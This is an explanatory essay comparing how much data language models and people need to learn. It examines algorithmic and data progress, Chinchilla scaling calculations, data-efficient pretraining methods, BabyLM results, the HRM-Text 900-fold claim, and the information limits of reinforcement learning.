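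Statistical models avoid such absurd results but depend on doubtful assumptions. Ho and colleagues implicitly assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Ho says that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be up to nine times slower than they estimated.

The estimates also count different things. Some studies use benchmarks that companies can train for specifically, which makes progress look faster than it is on other work. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, has a similar effect because they usually don't count the computation used to train the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computation, but it relied on that model's training, which the 3% leaves out.

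### The case that better data did most of the work

Improving ten times a year would amount to a million-fold improvement over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two networks don't look very different. He thinks that better data explains much of the measured progress, and that the best version of this argument is in Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge says that few truly algorithmic improvements have had a large effect, and that better data has had a much larger effect than most of them. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter and rewrite text, generate more of it with other models, and choose it to match the tasks they care about. They also spend billions of dollars on data.

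Gundlach and colleagues came to a different explanation through experiments. They trained small networks with and without the main improvements of the period and compared the computation each needed to reach the same error. At this scale, all the improvements together reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the standard design before the transformer. Multiplying the savings from each improvement gives a factor of 21.7, so the savings overlap.

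The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. It reduced the compute needed to reach an easy error target by a factor of 7.9, and a harder one by a factor of 29. Extrapolating to the amounts of training compute used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, and that Chinchilla scaling reduced it by another factor of 3.7. They estimate a total factor of 3,360 for all improvements, compared with Ho and colleagues' 22,000. They did no experiments on datasets, and list data selection among the possible reasons for the difference.

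On this account, much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions is one design from 2017, the transformer, which became more valuable as training budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger transformers with one later improvement becomes 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but no more efficient over time when compared with an ordinary transformer. An advantage over LSTMs is therefore weak evidence that learning improved between recent generations, since all of them use transformers.

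The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, whose largest transformers had 29 million parameters. The 2023 training budgets were about 100,000 times larger than those of the LSTM runs. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated to budgets about eight times larger still and estimated a total saving of more than 20,000-fold.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, tried to estimate how much different kinds of improvement have contributed. He guesses that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have saved less than a factor of ten. As a check, he considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, or 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests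 that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, better use of the hardware 2.5, and better data 8. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show that his account is possible but don't confirm it.

### A direct comparison of old and new methods

Patel and Han studied this question by training new models instead of estimating from past results. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe (the network design and training settings) and one public text collection, from GPT-2's recipe with OpenWebText to OLMo-2's recipe with UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of recipes and collections, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, newer data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

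Together, the two kinds of improvement gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Multiplying those two factors would give 44, so each kind of improvement seems to help less when the other is already in place.

The factor of 3.7 can be roughly converted into tokens because it compares recipes with the data held fixed. Under Chinchilla scaling, parameters and tokens shrink together as computation shrinks, so a recipe that needs 3.7 times less computation would need about 1.9 (√3.7) times fewer tokens. If the entire saving came from tokens, it would need 3.7 times fewer. At these rates, even a 50,000-fold gap between models and people would take 50 to 100 years to close, so forecasters who expect it to close soon are relying on something other than this kind of steady improvement.

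But these experiments were small. GPT-3 used tens of thousands of times more computation than their largest training run, and some improvements may only matter in bigger networks. Patel and Han think newer recipes helped mainly by making enormous training runs possible, since older recipes tend to become unstable or run out of memory. Data improvements, by contrast, may matter less at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a paper which found that filtering data helps when computation is scarce, but that it is best not to filter at all when there is enough computation.

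Some recent training recipes may save more. Moonshot AI says that it trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, a method for adjusting a network's parameters, partly for its "token efficiency". *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article, says that K2's successor, Kimi K3 (2026), improved scaling efficiency by roughly 2.5 times. If that figure refers to computation, the same square-root calculation gives 1.6 times fewer tokens in one generation, which would be much faster than the trend in Patel and Han's experiment. However, the 2.5 figure comes from the model's own developer.

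Better data reduces the number of tokens a model needs, but it doesn't make the model better at learning from the same data, so it won't speed up learning in a domain that lacks good data. Developers could make large gains by filtering the web because it already contained plenty of good text. There may be nothing comparable to filter for the work of a particular hospital or factory.

### Do open models catch up by copying data?

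In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel gives a separate reason to doubt that secret methods are responsible for most of the progress. He cites an Epoch AI finding that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed models by only about four months. Rivals can train on outputs collected through a closed model's public interface, he reasons, but they can't copy its network design or training settings that way. He thinks they would take longer to catch up if most of the progress depended on such methods.

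Distillation probably helps open models catch up quickly, but there are other possible explanations. Training methods also spread because researchers publish them and change employers. For example, Moonshot AI's report on K2 describes a method for keeping large training runs stable, which anyone can use. Rivals also save effort by knowing in advance that a result is possible. If open models do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, the true delay may be longer than four months.

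Developers of open models also produce some of their training data themselves. Moonshot AI built a large system for generating examples of models using tools, and trained K2 further in real and simulated environments. Ho writes that distillation doesn't fully explain how Chinese models have been catching up with American ones.

Even if copied data explained the whole effect, we wouldn't know whether sample efficiency had improved. Suppose someone published a method that needed a tenth of the data and every company adopted it within weeks. Open models would still trail by a few months, and their developers would still copy outputs from the leaders. A more useful test would be whether open models fall further behind when companies restrict access to their models' outputs. If the gap grew sharply while published methods kept spreading, Patel's explanation would look much stronger.

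### Progress on video games

Sample efficiency is easier to track in games because the task stays the same. An Atari frame contains the same information now as it did in 2015, so nobody can improve the result by finding better frames. Florian Dorner's *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* took the scores of older programs as fixed targets and used published training curves to find how many samples later programs needed to reach them.

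The number of frames needed to match the median score of DQN, a program from 2015, over 57 Atari games halved about every 11 months. For matching the scores of other programs, the halving time ranged from 10 to 18 months. On simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, it was 5 to 24 months for programs that received exact positions and 4 to 9 months for those that worked from images. Ho and colleagues summarise Dorner's results as 5 to 18 months, but his full range is 4 to 24 months.

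Over the same period, sample efficiency rose quickly, but the most ambitious Atari projects also used 450 times as much data. They went from 200 million frames per game, or 39 days of play, to 90 billion, or nearly 48 years (the paper says 39 hours, but its frame counts give days). The best scores improved about twice as fast when the number of frames was unlimited, which suggests that roughly half of the progress came from extra data. The growth in data use alone would wrongly suggest that the programs were getting worse at learning.

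These rates can't continue for long. If the trend on one walking task held, a program would learn from a single sample within six and a half years. Part of the progress came from researchers paying more attention to sample efficiency. Researchers adjusted the settings of a program called Rainbow, mostly to make it update its network more often for each new sample, and cut the samples it needed to reach a given score by more than a factor of ten. Language model developers had less reason to work on sample efficiency while public text was plentiful, so their slower progress may partly reflect a lack of effort. If so, it could speed up as good text becomes scarce.

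### The experiment that would settle it

The decisive test for language models would be to train models with old and new recipes on the same dataset and compare how many tokens each recipe needs to reach a given score on text and tasks outside that dataset. Researchers could take the recipes for GPT-2, OLMo-2 and several models in between, and run each on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion tokens from the dataset. They would give each recipe the network size and amount of computation that suited it best, and spend equal effort tuning each one.

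Patel and Han instead fixed the computation and let the number of tokens vary to find the best mix, so a recipe could do well by training a smaller network on more text. Because they varied network size at each compute budget, their existing runs may already contain a first answer for very small models.

Larger versions would cost much more and be harder to interpret. If GPT-2's recipe became unstable in a big network, repairing it would give it credit for later inventions, but leaving it unstable would make the new recipe look infinitely better. Reporting both results is probably fairest. Companies would also have to run the newest recipes themselves, since many are secret.

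If the newest recipe needed about as much text as GPT-2's, Patel would be right that pretraining has hardly become more sample-efficient, and better scores would have to come from better data and more computation. If the newest recipe instead saved text, and the saving grew with network size, small experiments would understate the progress. Neither result would measure in-context learning, which can improve even if pretraining doesn't.

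## Can larger models or better use of text close the gap?

A larger language model needs less text to reach the same score. But according to the best-known formula, if the smaller model was already the best size for its training budget, a larger one can cut the text needed by a factor of about seven at most. Researchers have also cut it by a factor of 1.5 to 10 by making better use of the text they had, mostly in very small experiments. Neither saving comes close to closing a gap of 50,000 times or more, and most of these savings require far more computation.

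### How much text could an infinitely large model save?

The formula is the scaling law from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to more than 400 training runs:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

As before, the second term is the error from having a finite number of parameters, *N*, and the third is the error from having a finite number of training tokens, *D*.

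Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computation, about 6*ND* operations, and divides it between parameters and text to get the lowest error. At the best division, 1% more parameters must reduce the error by as much as 1% more text does, since otherwise the developer could gain by shifting computation from one to the other. Setting the two effects equal gives

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

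So the error from finite size is *β*/*α* times the error from finite text, and the two together are (1 + *β*/*α*) times the error from finite text. An infinitely large model has only the error from finite text. It can therefore reach the same total with a smaller number of tokens, *D′*, for which

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

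*A* and *B* cancel, which leaves only the two exponents. Three published fits give similar answers:

| Fit | *α* | *β* | Text saved by an infinitely large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Corrected, 2024 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| A different text collection, 2023 | 0.3527 | 0.3527 | 7.1 times |

The corrected values come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which recovered 240 of the original training runs from the coloured dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. It found that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. The original constants also imply that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, so a sevenfold saving is the better estimate. Moving either exponent by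 one standard error keeps the saving between 6.6 and 7.8 times. The last row uses the fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023).

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, this is what larger networks would need to match it:

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Computation, relative to Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 |
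| 700 billion | 390 billion | 2.8 |
| 150 trillion | 210 billion | 320 |
| Infinite | 190 billion | Infinite |

A network ten times larger already gets about half of the possible saving, at a moderate price. The rest is extremely expensive. (The last row is 7.4 times less text than Chinchilla used, not 7.1, because by these constants Chinchilla was slightly too small for its budget.)

Increasing a model's size can save much more text when the starting model is small. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter only minimises error for a fixed training budget. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than the rule recommends. By the corrected formula, a model with 34 billion parameters could match it with 645 billion tokens, and an infinitely large one with 90 billion. That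 is about 170 times less text than Meta used, and moving to 34 billion parameters, the best size for training, accounts for a factor of 23. Some of the gap between models and people therefore exists because developers chose to train small models on more text to make them cheaper to run.

### Does the size of the brain explain human efficiency?

A popular explanation for human sample efficiency is that the brain is an enormous network. It has roughly 150 trillion synapses, while unconfirmed rumours put one of the largest AI models, Claude Mythos, at about 10 trillion parameters. On this view, brains evolved under the opposite constraint to the one AI companies face. An animal's lifetime limits how much it can experience, but it can grow more connections if it gets enough food to sustain them. We should then expect brains to have a huge number of parameters and to learn from very little data,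 using computation inefficiently to reduce the experience they need.

The scaling law gives this argument some support, but far too little to explain the gap. In the table above, a network with one parameter per synapse needs 210 billion tokens to match Chinchilla. A person encounters about 270 million tokens of language by age 18, roughly 800 times fewer. Counting each synapse as a hundred parameters makes little difference, because even the infinite network needs 190 billion tokens. Size could explain more of the gap between a person and the small Llama model. Llama's 15 trillion tokens are about 55,000 times a person's total, and size could account for a factor of 170, leaving a factor of more than 300 unexplained.

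With 150 trillion parameters and a person's 270 million tokens, the formula gives about the same error as it does for a network with 75 million parameters trained on 1.9 billion tokens. GPT-2 had more text than that in 2019, so if size were the only difference between people and language models, an 18-year-old would write worse than GPT-2.

These calculations assume that we can compare people and models by how accurately they predict text. People are worse than language models at guessing the next word but much better at other things, so a formula fitted to prediction error may miss whatever makes human learning efficient.

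The formula could also fail for a network as unusual as the brain. It adds the error from finite size to the error from finite text, so it doesn't allow for larger networks learning more from each token. If they do, *B* would fall as *N* grows, and the saving could be much greater than sevenfold. No training run has tested this anywhere near the brain's proportions, which would be about 550,000 parameters per token of language. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter (less than 0.4) because the formula fitted them badly. Some of these runs had errors up to 70% higher than runs with similar computation. So in the known failures, large networks did worse than the formula predicts.

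Extrapolating the formula is risky even with ordinary proportions of parameters to text. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to training runs that used little computation and then predicted runs that used up to 50 times more. The predictions got worse as the difference in computation grew. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the usual starting values for the fitting procedure are entirely heuristic. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original advice on how to divide computation between parameters and text. The formula is therefore a fairly good guide to the next training run, but only a rough guide to a network 2,000 times larger than Chinchilla.

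An experiment with about as much text as a person meets is better evidence. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained networks with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. They tuned the training settings at each size, and the error then fell steadily as the networks grew:

$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

with *N* in billions. Going from 300 million to 1.4 billion parameters reduced the error by about 0.13. Going from 1.4 billion to infinity would reduce it by only 0.035 more. This is also an extrapolation, from four sizes. But it suggests that on a human-sized diet of text, a network soon becomes large enough that further growth hardly helps.

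### Reading the same text more than once

The scaling law assumes that a model sees each token once. The simplest way to get more from a fixed collection of text is to train on it several times. Training for up to about four passes lowers the error almost as much as training on the same amount of fresh text.

Kim and colleagues found that, with standard settings, repeated passes over the same text eventually made their networks overfit, meaning they memorised details of the training text and got worse on new text. Making the network larger had the same effect, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The formula in the earlier paper *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* implies that more passes never do harm, but that paper also observed overfitting and excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

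Kim and colleagues prevented overfitting with much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero throughout training. A parameter stays large only if it is repeatedly useful, so the network has less room for details that appear only once. The best value for their largest networks was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. With stronger weight decay, larger networks again did better than smaller ones.

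Training several networks separately and averaging their predictions, called ensembling, produced larger gains. Three 300-million-parameter networks together did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. One explanation is that a document usually contains several clues to what comes next, and a single network tends to rely on one of them. Networks that start from different random parameters may rely on different clues, so together they use more of the text.

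Kim and colleagues estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match all of these methods combined. This figure compares the estimated limits of both approaches as the number and size of the networks go to infinity, so nobody has trained a model that achieves it. But part of the gain doesn't require a huge final model. They trained one network with 300 million parameters on the outputs of eight others, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging them.

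Training still takes considerable computation. Under the 20-token rule, a network trained on 200 million tokens would have only 10 million parameters and make a single pass through the text. Training a network with 300 million parameters for 16 passes, as Kim and colleagues did, takes 480 times as much computation as that. Training an ensemble of eight such networks takes 3,840 times as much.

A public contest has tested similar ideas since February 2026. In Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), entrants train a model on 100 million tokens of web text, and the model with the lowest error on other text wins. The contest has a one-hour track on a single eight-chip server, a 15-minute track and a track with almost no limit on computation. Q Labs' first entry, a network with 2.7 billion parameters, trained in 47 minutes for about $12 and had an error of 3.402. A day later, averaging eight such networks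 reduced the error to 3.264. By 7 March, entrants had reduced it to 3.126 with a better network design, longer training, and a method in which each network learned partly from the previous network's predictions. The entry that reached 3.126 trained for 16 hours, about 20 times as long as the first.

On 19 March, Q Labs announced that ten networks with 1.8 billion parameters each had used a tenth of the data to match a standard model trained on a billion tokens. The standard model didn't have the heavy weight decay that Q Labs used even in its first entry, so part of the improvement comes from tuning one network properly for scarce data. Part of it also took little compute. On the one-hour track, entrants reduced the error from 3.402 to 3.295 in five days with changes such as shuffling the text before each pass.

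### Having a model rewrite the text

Developers can have a model write new versions of a document instead of repeating the original. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a 2025 method, finds pairs of similar documents in a collection and trains a model to write one from the other. To do this well, the model has to learn what the two documents have in common. It then writes new documents related to the existing ones, which developers add to the training text. This gets extra information from the collection, because ordinary training never directly uses the fact that two documents are about the same idea.

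This method has been tested at a larger scale than most, on models of 3 billion and 6 billion parameters with up to a trillion training tokens. It did better than repeating the original text, and recovered up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much unique text would have given. If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of text, that equals the improvement from about six times as much unique text (20<sup>0.6</sup>). The model that writes the new documents learns only from the original collection, though the researchers used an outside model to find pairs of similar documents.

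In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, to expand a training set of 164,000 web documents (200 million tokens). It rewrote each document 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia article. A network with 300 million parameters, trained on the originals and the rewrites, reached the same error as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text. The gain levelled off at about 32 rewrites per document.

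They then joined all the versions of a document into one long "megadocument", usually with the original at the end, which increased the saving to 1.64 times. They suggest that putting the original last helps because the rewritten versions leave out details, so predicting the original from them is harder and teaches the model more. The best method increased the saving to 1.80 times by having Llama insert explanations into the original document, each connecting what came before to what came next. These gains added to those from ensembling.

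However, Llama 3.1 had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times the text in the experiment, and some of its knowledge probably went into the text it rewrote. Kim and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain all of the gain, because the rewritten text helped more capable student models even more, and other researchers have improved models with text that the models wrote themselves. They used Llama because a model trained on 200 million tokens can't reliably follow instructions to rewrite text. A model must already be fairly good to write useful training text, so the method may save little data for a learner that starts from nothing.

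### Practice on patterns before language

A model can also learn some general skills from data that contains no language. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells where a fixed rule determines how each cell changes at each step. They gave each sequence a different random rule and dropped sequences that were too simple or too chaotic. To predict the next step, the network had to work out the rule from the steps so far. The researchers hoped it would later use the same skill on text.

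After about 160 million tokens of this practice, the network learned ordinary text, mathematics or code 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Using 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text in the same way helped less. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones.

*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results. The researchers first trained models on cellular automata, artificial grammars, piano music or protein sequences, and then trained each model on English, Dutch and Chinese. The best models needed about 60% of the usual number of tokens to reach the same error, even counting the initial training data. But they didn't do reliably better on tests of language skill, where most effects were about one percentage point. Training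 first on English Wikipedia worked far better than training first on any of the other sources.

The two groups disagree about whether patterns can be better practice than real text, but they used different automata. Veitsman and colleagues used rows of cells in which each cell depended only on itself and its two neighbours, and the noisier version had lost its advantage by 220 million tokens. The right level of complexity may matter a great deal. Even so, the largest saving from this kind of practice is less than twofold.

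*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) also removes the hand-picked patterns. It starts with two untrained networks. One writes short programs in a very simple programming language that can express any computation, and the other learns to predict their output. The writer is rewarded for programs whose output would move the learner's parameters further in the direction they had recently been moving. Programs that output random noise don't do this, and neither do programs the learner has mastered. The researchers first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but that would also have rewarded random noise.

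The networks trained on up to 34 billion tokens of this output and no natural data, although the researchers used a little text and DNA to choose the training settings. With more computation, the networks got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and music. They improved much more slowly when trained on randomly chosen programs, so choosing useful programs matters.

Cowsik and colleagues call this an initial proof of concept. They tested whether general patterns such as copying and nesting carry over to natural data, but didn't measure how much less text a language model would then need. Self-play can't supply facts about the world, so at best it could replace the part of pretraining that teaches a model how to find patterns.

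### Training on as many words as a child hears

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how well models can learn from about as much language as a child hears. Entrants in its main English track may use a dataset of up to 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. The smaller track limits the dataset to 10 million words, and training may cover at most 100 million words in total, counting repeats. Frank estimates that a child takes ten months to hear 10 million words in the most talkative homes and about eight years in the least talkative.

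The rules for 2026 combine nine scores. Seven measure language and reasoning skills, and the other two compare the model with people, for example by checking whether it learns words in the same order as children do. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, give the public leaderboard for the smaller track on 8 September. Their own model led with 42.25, and the best entries from other teams scored between 40.67 and 41.80. These were public submissions, not the final judging. The overall score isn't a percentage of language understood, so the separate tests are more informative:

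| Test | Range among the leading entries | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence of two | 67 to 73 | 50 |
| Everyday physical common sense | 36 to 41 | 37.5 |

The best models learned a fair amount of grammar from 10 million words but almost no physical common sense. They were also poor at tracking an object's location after someone had moved it, scoring 17 to 29. An eight-year-old from a quiet home does these things easily, though the child also has a lot of experience moving objects.

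Yang and colleagues had an automated research system, Qiushi Engine, design and run the experiments. One of its methods was to hide the words near the one to be predicted, so that the model had to use earlier text. Otherwise, a model can often rely on nearby words, predicting "drawer" after "key" without following the story. Their improved model scored only 0.23 points more than their previous one. Entrants in earlier years also tried putting easy texts before hard ones, as adults are supposed to do for children, and gained little.

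The data savings above are in the text needed to reach a given prediction error, but in BabyLM, models trained on a child's amount of text still lack skills that every child has. Because this track's models learn only from text, the results don't show whether the models need a better learning method or the rest of a child's experience.

### HRM-Text and the 900-fold claim

In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a much larger reduction in training data. They trained a billion-parameter model for about $1,500, and it did about as well on several benchmarks as open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They say it used 100 to 900 times fewer training tokens. If this were a gain in sample efficiency, it would close much of the gap with people.

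The figure of 900 is generous to HRM-Text. It comes from dividing the 36 trillion tokens that Qwen3.5 2B processed by the 40 billion different tokens in HRM-Text's training data. HRM-Text repeated some of those tokens and processed 60 billion in total, so the ratio of tokens processed is 600.

Unlike a standard transformer, HRM-Text passes each input through the same layers several times, with one part of the network updating slowly and another quickly. But Wang and colleagues also trained a standard transformer of the same size on the same data, with about the same computation. In the table below, GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems and MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam.

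| Model | Tokens processed | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text 1B | 60 billion | 60.7 | 84.5 |
| Standard transformer 1B, same data | 170 billion | 53.2 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 trillion | 58.0 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 36 trillion | 64.5 | 53.0 |

The standard transformer beats Qwen by 22 points on the mathematics problems, after processing about 200 times fewer tokens. So most of the saving on that test does not come from the new network, and some of it comes from the training method. Wang and colleagues trained only on questions with answers, and counted errors only in the answers. They also let the network read each question in both directions. Without these two changes, the standard transformer scored 48.4 on the same problems.

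The rest comes largely from the data. This collection consists almost entirely of worked answers to exam questions, which are rare in web text. Its largest source, FLAN, includes practice questions from some of the benchmarks used to test the model, such as DROP and BoolQ. Wang and colleagues checked for copies of the test questions and found no consistent benefit from them, but a model can gain a lot from practising on the same kind of question.

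Larger models also wrote part of the data. The collection includes rewritten Wikipedia articles, mathematics solutions from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, and answers from models trained by reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues removed the long reasoning that led to those answers. Judging by the sampling limits in the paper, the sources labelled synthetic make up very roughly 12 billion of the 40 billion tokens. The models that wrote them had each learned from trillions of tokens. The 900-fold figure leaves those tokens out, which is the same accounting problem as with DistilBERT.

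Researchers have no agreed way to divide a teacher model's training data among its students. Teachers also did not write all the text, since FLAN consists mainly of existing datasets turned into questions and answers. Even so, the 900-fold figure mostly measures how much the choice of data matters for these tests, not how efficiently the model learns. The fair comparison for the network design is with the standard transformer, which it beat by 7.6 points on MMLU and 9.5 on GSM8K. The model's lead over Llama 3.2 on MMLU is small, and three other open models, including Qwen, scored higher. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that broad knowledge still depends on larger models and more varied data.

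### What the savings cost, and at what scale they work

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by 3%. At those rates, developers would have 256 times as much computation in four years but only 13% more text. Training methods that seem very wasteful of computation today could then become normal.

No one has published a demonstration of any of the large savings at the scale of the leading models. The Slowrun contest uses 100 million tokens, and Kimi K2 was trained on 155,000 times as many. Q Labs says it is an open question whether the winning methods work at larger scales. Kim and colleagues predict from small runs that their savings will persist with more text. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining was tested at the largest scale, a trillion tokens, or about a fifteenth of Kimi K2's total. Moonshot AI rephrased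 some of the text for Kimi K2, but this doesn't show that the full savings carry over to a model of that scale. Companies may have unpublished results.

The savings also don't simply multiply. Weight decay, ensembling and rewriting all help a network avoid memorising its training text, so using one probably reduces the benefit of the others. Even a tenfold saving at the largest scale would only reduce a 50,000-fold gap to 5,000-fold.

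Ensembles and repeated training on the same text may be more useful in subjects with little text than in general pretraining. Kim and colleagues trained an existing model further on mathematics and found that an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than the usual method on all 73 billion, a 17.5-fold saving in data. A company with a few million pages of its own engineering records can't buy more of them, but it can afford to train on them many times.

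## How much experience does learning by trial and error take?

Reinforcement learning after pretraining takes an enormous amount of practice. A language model may attempt a single task hundreds of times, and each score provides very little information. Programs that practise inside a learned simulator need far less real experience, but researchers have shown this mainly in games and simulated control tasks.

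### How a language model learns from its own attempts

Training on tasks with checkable answers goes roughly like this:

1. A developer supplies a task and a grader. The task might be to fix a bug in a program, and the grader runs tests that fail until the bug is gone.
2. The model generates a group of rollouts for that task, say 64. It picks each token partly at random, so the rollouts differ.
3. The grader scores each rollout, often with just 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
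4. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the better rollouts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

A widely used method called GRPO compares each rollout with the others in its group. In the simplest version, the adjustment depends on the rollout's score minus the group's average. If 16 of 64 rollouts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts for +0.75 and each fail for −0.25. If all 64 fail, every rollout counts for zero and the model learns nothing.

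Every token in a rollout gets the same credit. If the model wasted an hour on a wrong theory before finding the bug, training reinforces that theory too. A rollout with perfect reasoning can also fail because the model put its answer in the wrong format.

Tasks therefore have to be difficult but not hopeless. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for an Epoch AI newsletter in January 2026. Several wanted models to pass a new task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 73%. At 0.1%, it is only 6%, and most of the computation is wasted. One interviewee suggested including some tasks that the model always fails, because it may begin to pass them after practising easier ones.

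### How much a score can teach

Information theory puts a limit on what a pass-or-fail score can teach. If a model passes a fraction *p* of its attempts, the average information in each score is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. The table compares this with the information from being shown the right answer, log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*):

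| Pass rate | Bits from a score | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 17 |

The last row describes an untrained model guessing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. If it learns only that its guess was wrong, it still has 99,999 candidates. Patel made this comparison in 2025 and concluded that reinforcement learning can compete with pretraining only once a model is already fairly good at the task. The comparison assumes many possible answers. If there are only two, a model that is told its guess was wrong can infer the right answer, so it learns as much from a score as from seeing the answer.

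Long rollouts make the problem worse. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model gets about 3 bits from each token for most of pretraining. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per competition mathematics problem, which gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses a million tokens per attempt. By these figures, pretraining offers between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token. (Ord's own summary gives a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000.)

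These are limits on the information available, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Graders can also give partial credit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. His most important caveat is that some bits are more useful than others. Whether a repair worked is always relevant to learning to repair things, while much of pretraining goes into predicting details like the exact wording of a comment on a discussion board.

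Reinforcement learning often produces large gains within a few hundred parameter updates, and sometimes within ten. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which describes itself as speculative, argues that this is possible because the scores used in training contain few bits, but all of them concern the task. According to the essay, pretraining provides far more information, but most of it is unrelated to the task and acts as noise.

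The 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes reinforcement learning as a way to make synthetic data, since computation finds the correct rollouts and the model then learns to predict them. The best evidence that reinforcement learning does more than this is the essay's report that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts works less well. The failed rollouts may explain part of the difference. If a habit appears equally often in successes and failures, reinforcement learning encourages it in one and discourages it in the other, so the effects roughly cancel out, whereas fine-tuning on successes alone reinforces the habit.

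The essay calls reinforcement learning "vastly more sample efficient than pretraining", but this depends on what we count. As an invented example, suppose training adjusts a model ten times, using 100 new tasks each time, with 64 rollouts per task and 10,000 tokens per rollout. People have to write only 1,000 tasks, but the model makes 64,000 attempts and writes 640 million tokens, more than twice as much language as a person meets by age 18. The scores for those attempts contain at most 64,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes.

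Both sides agree that this works only if the pretrained model can nearly do the task already. Eight kilobytes might be enough to make a model check its work before answering, but they couldn't teach it English. Older game-playing programs started from nothing and had to learn everything from the score, which helps explain why they needed so much play. When a language model is too far from succeeding at a task, developers first train it on examples of similar work, a stage called mid-training.

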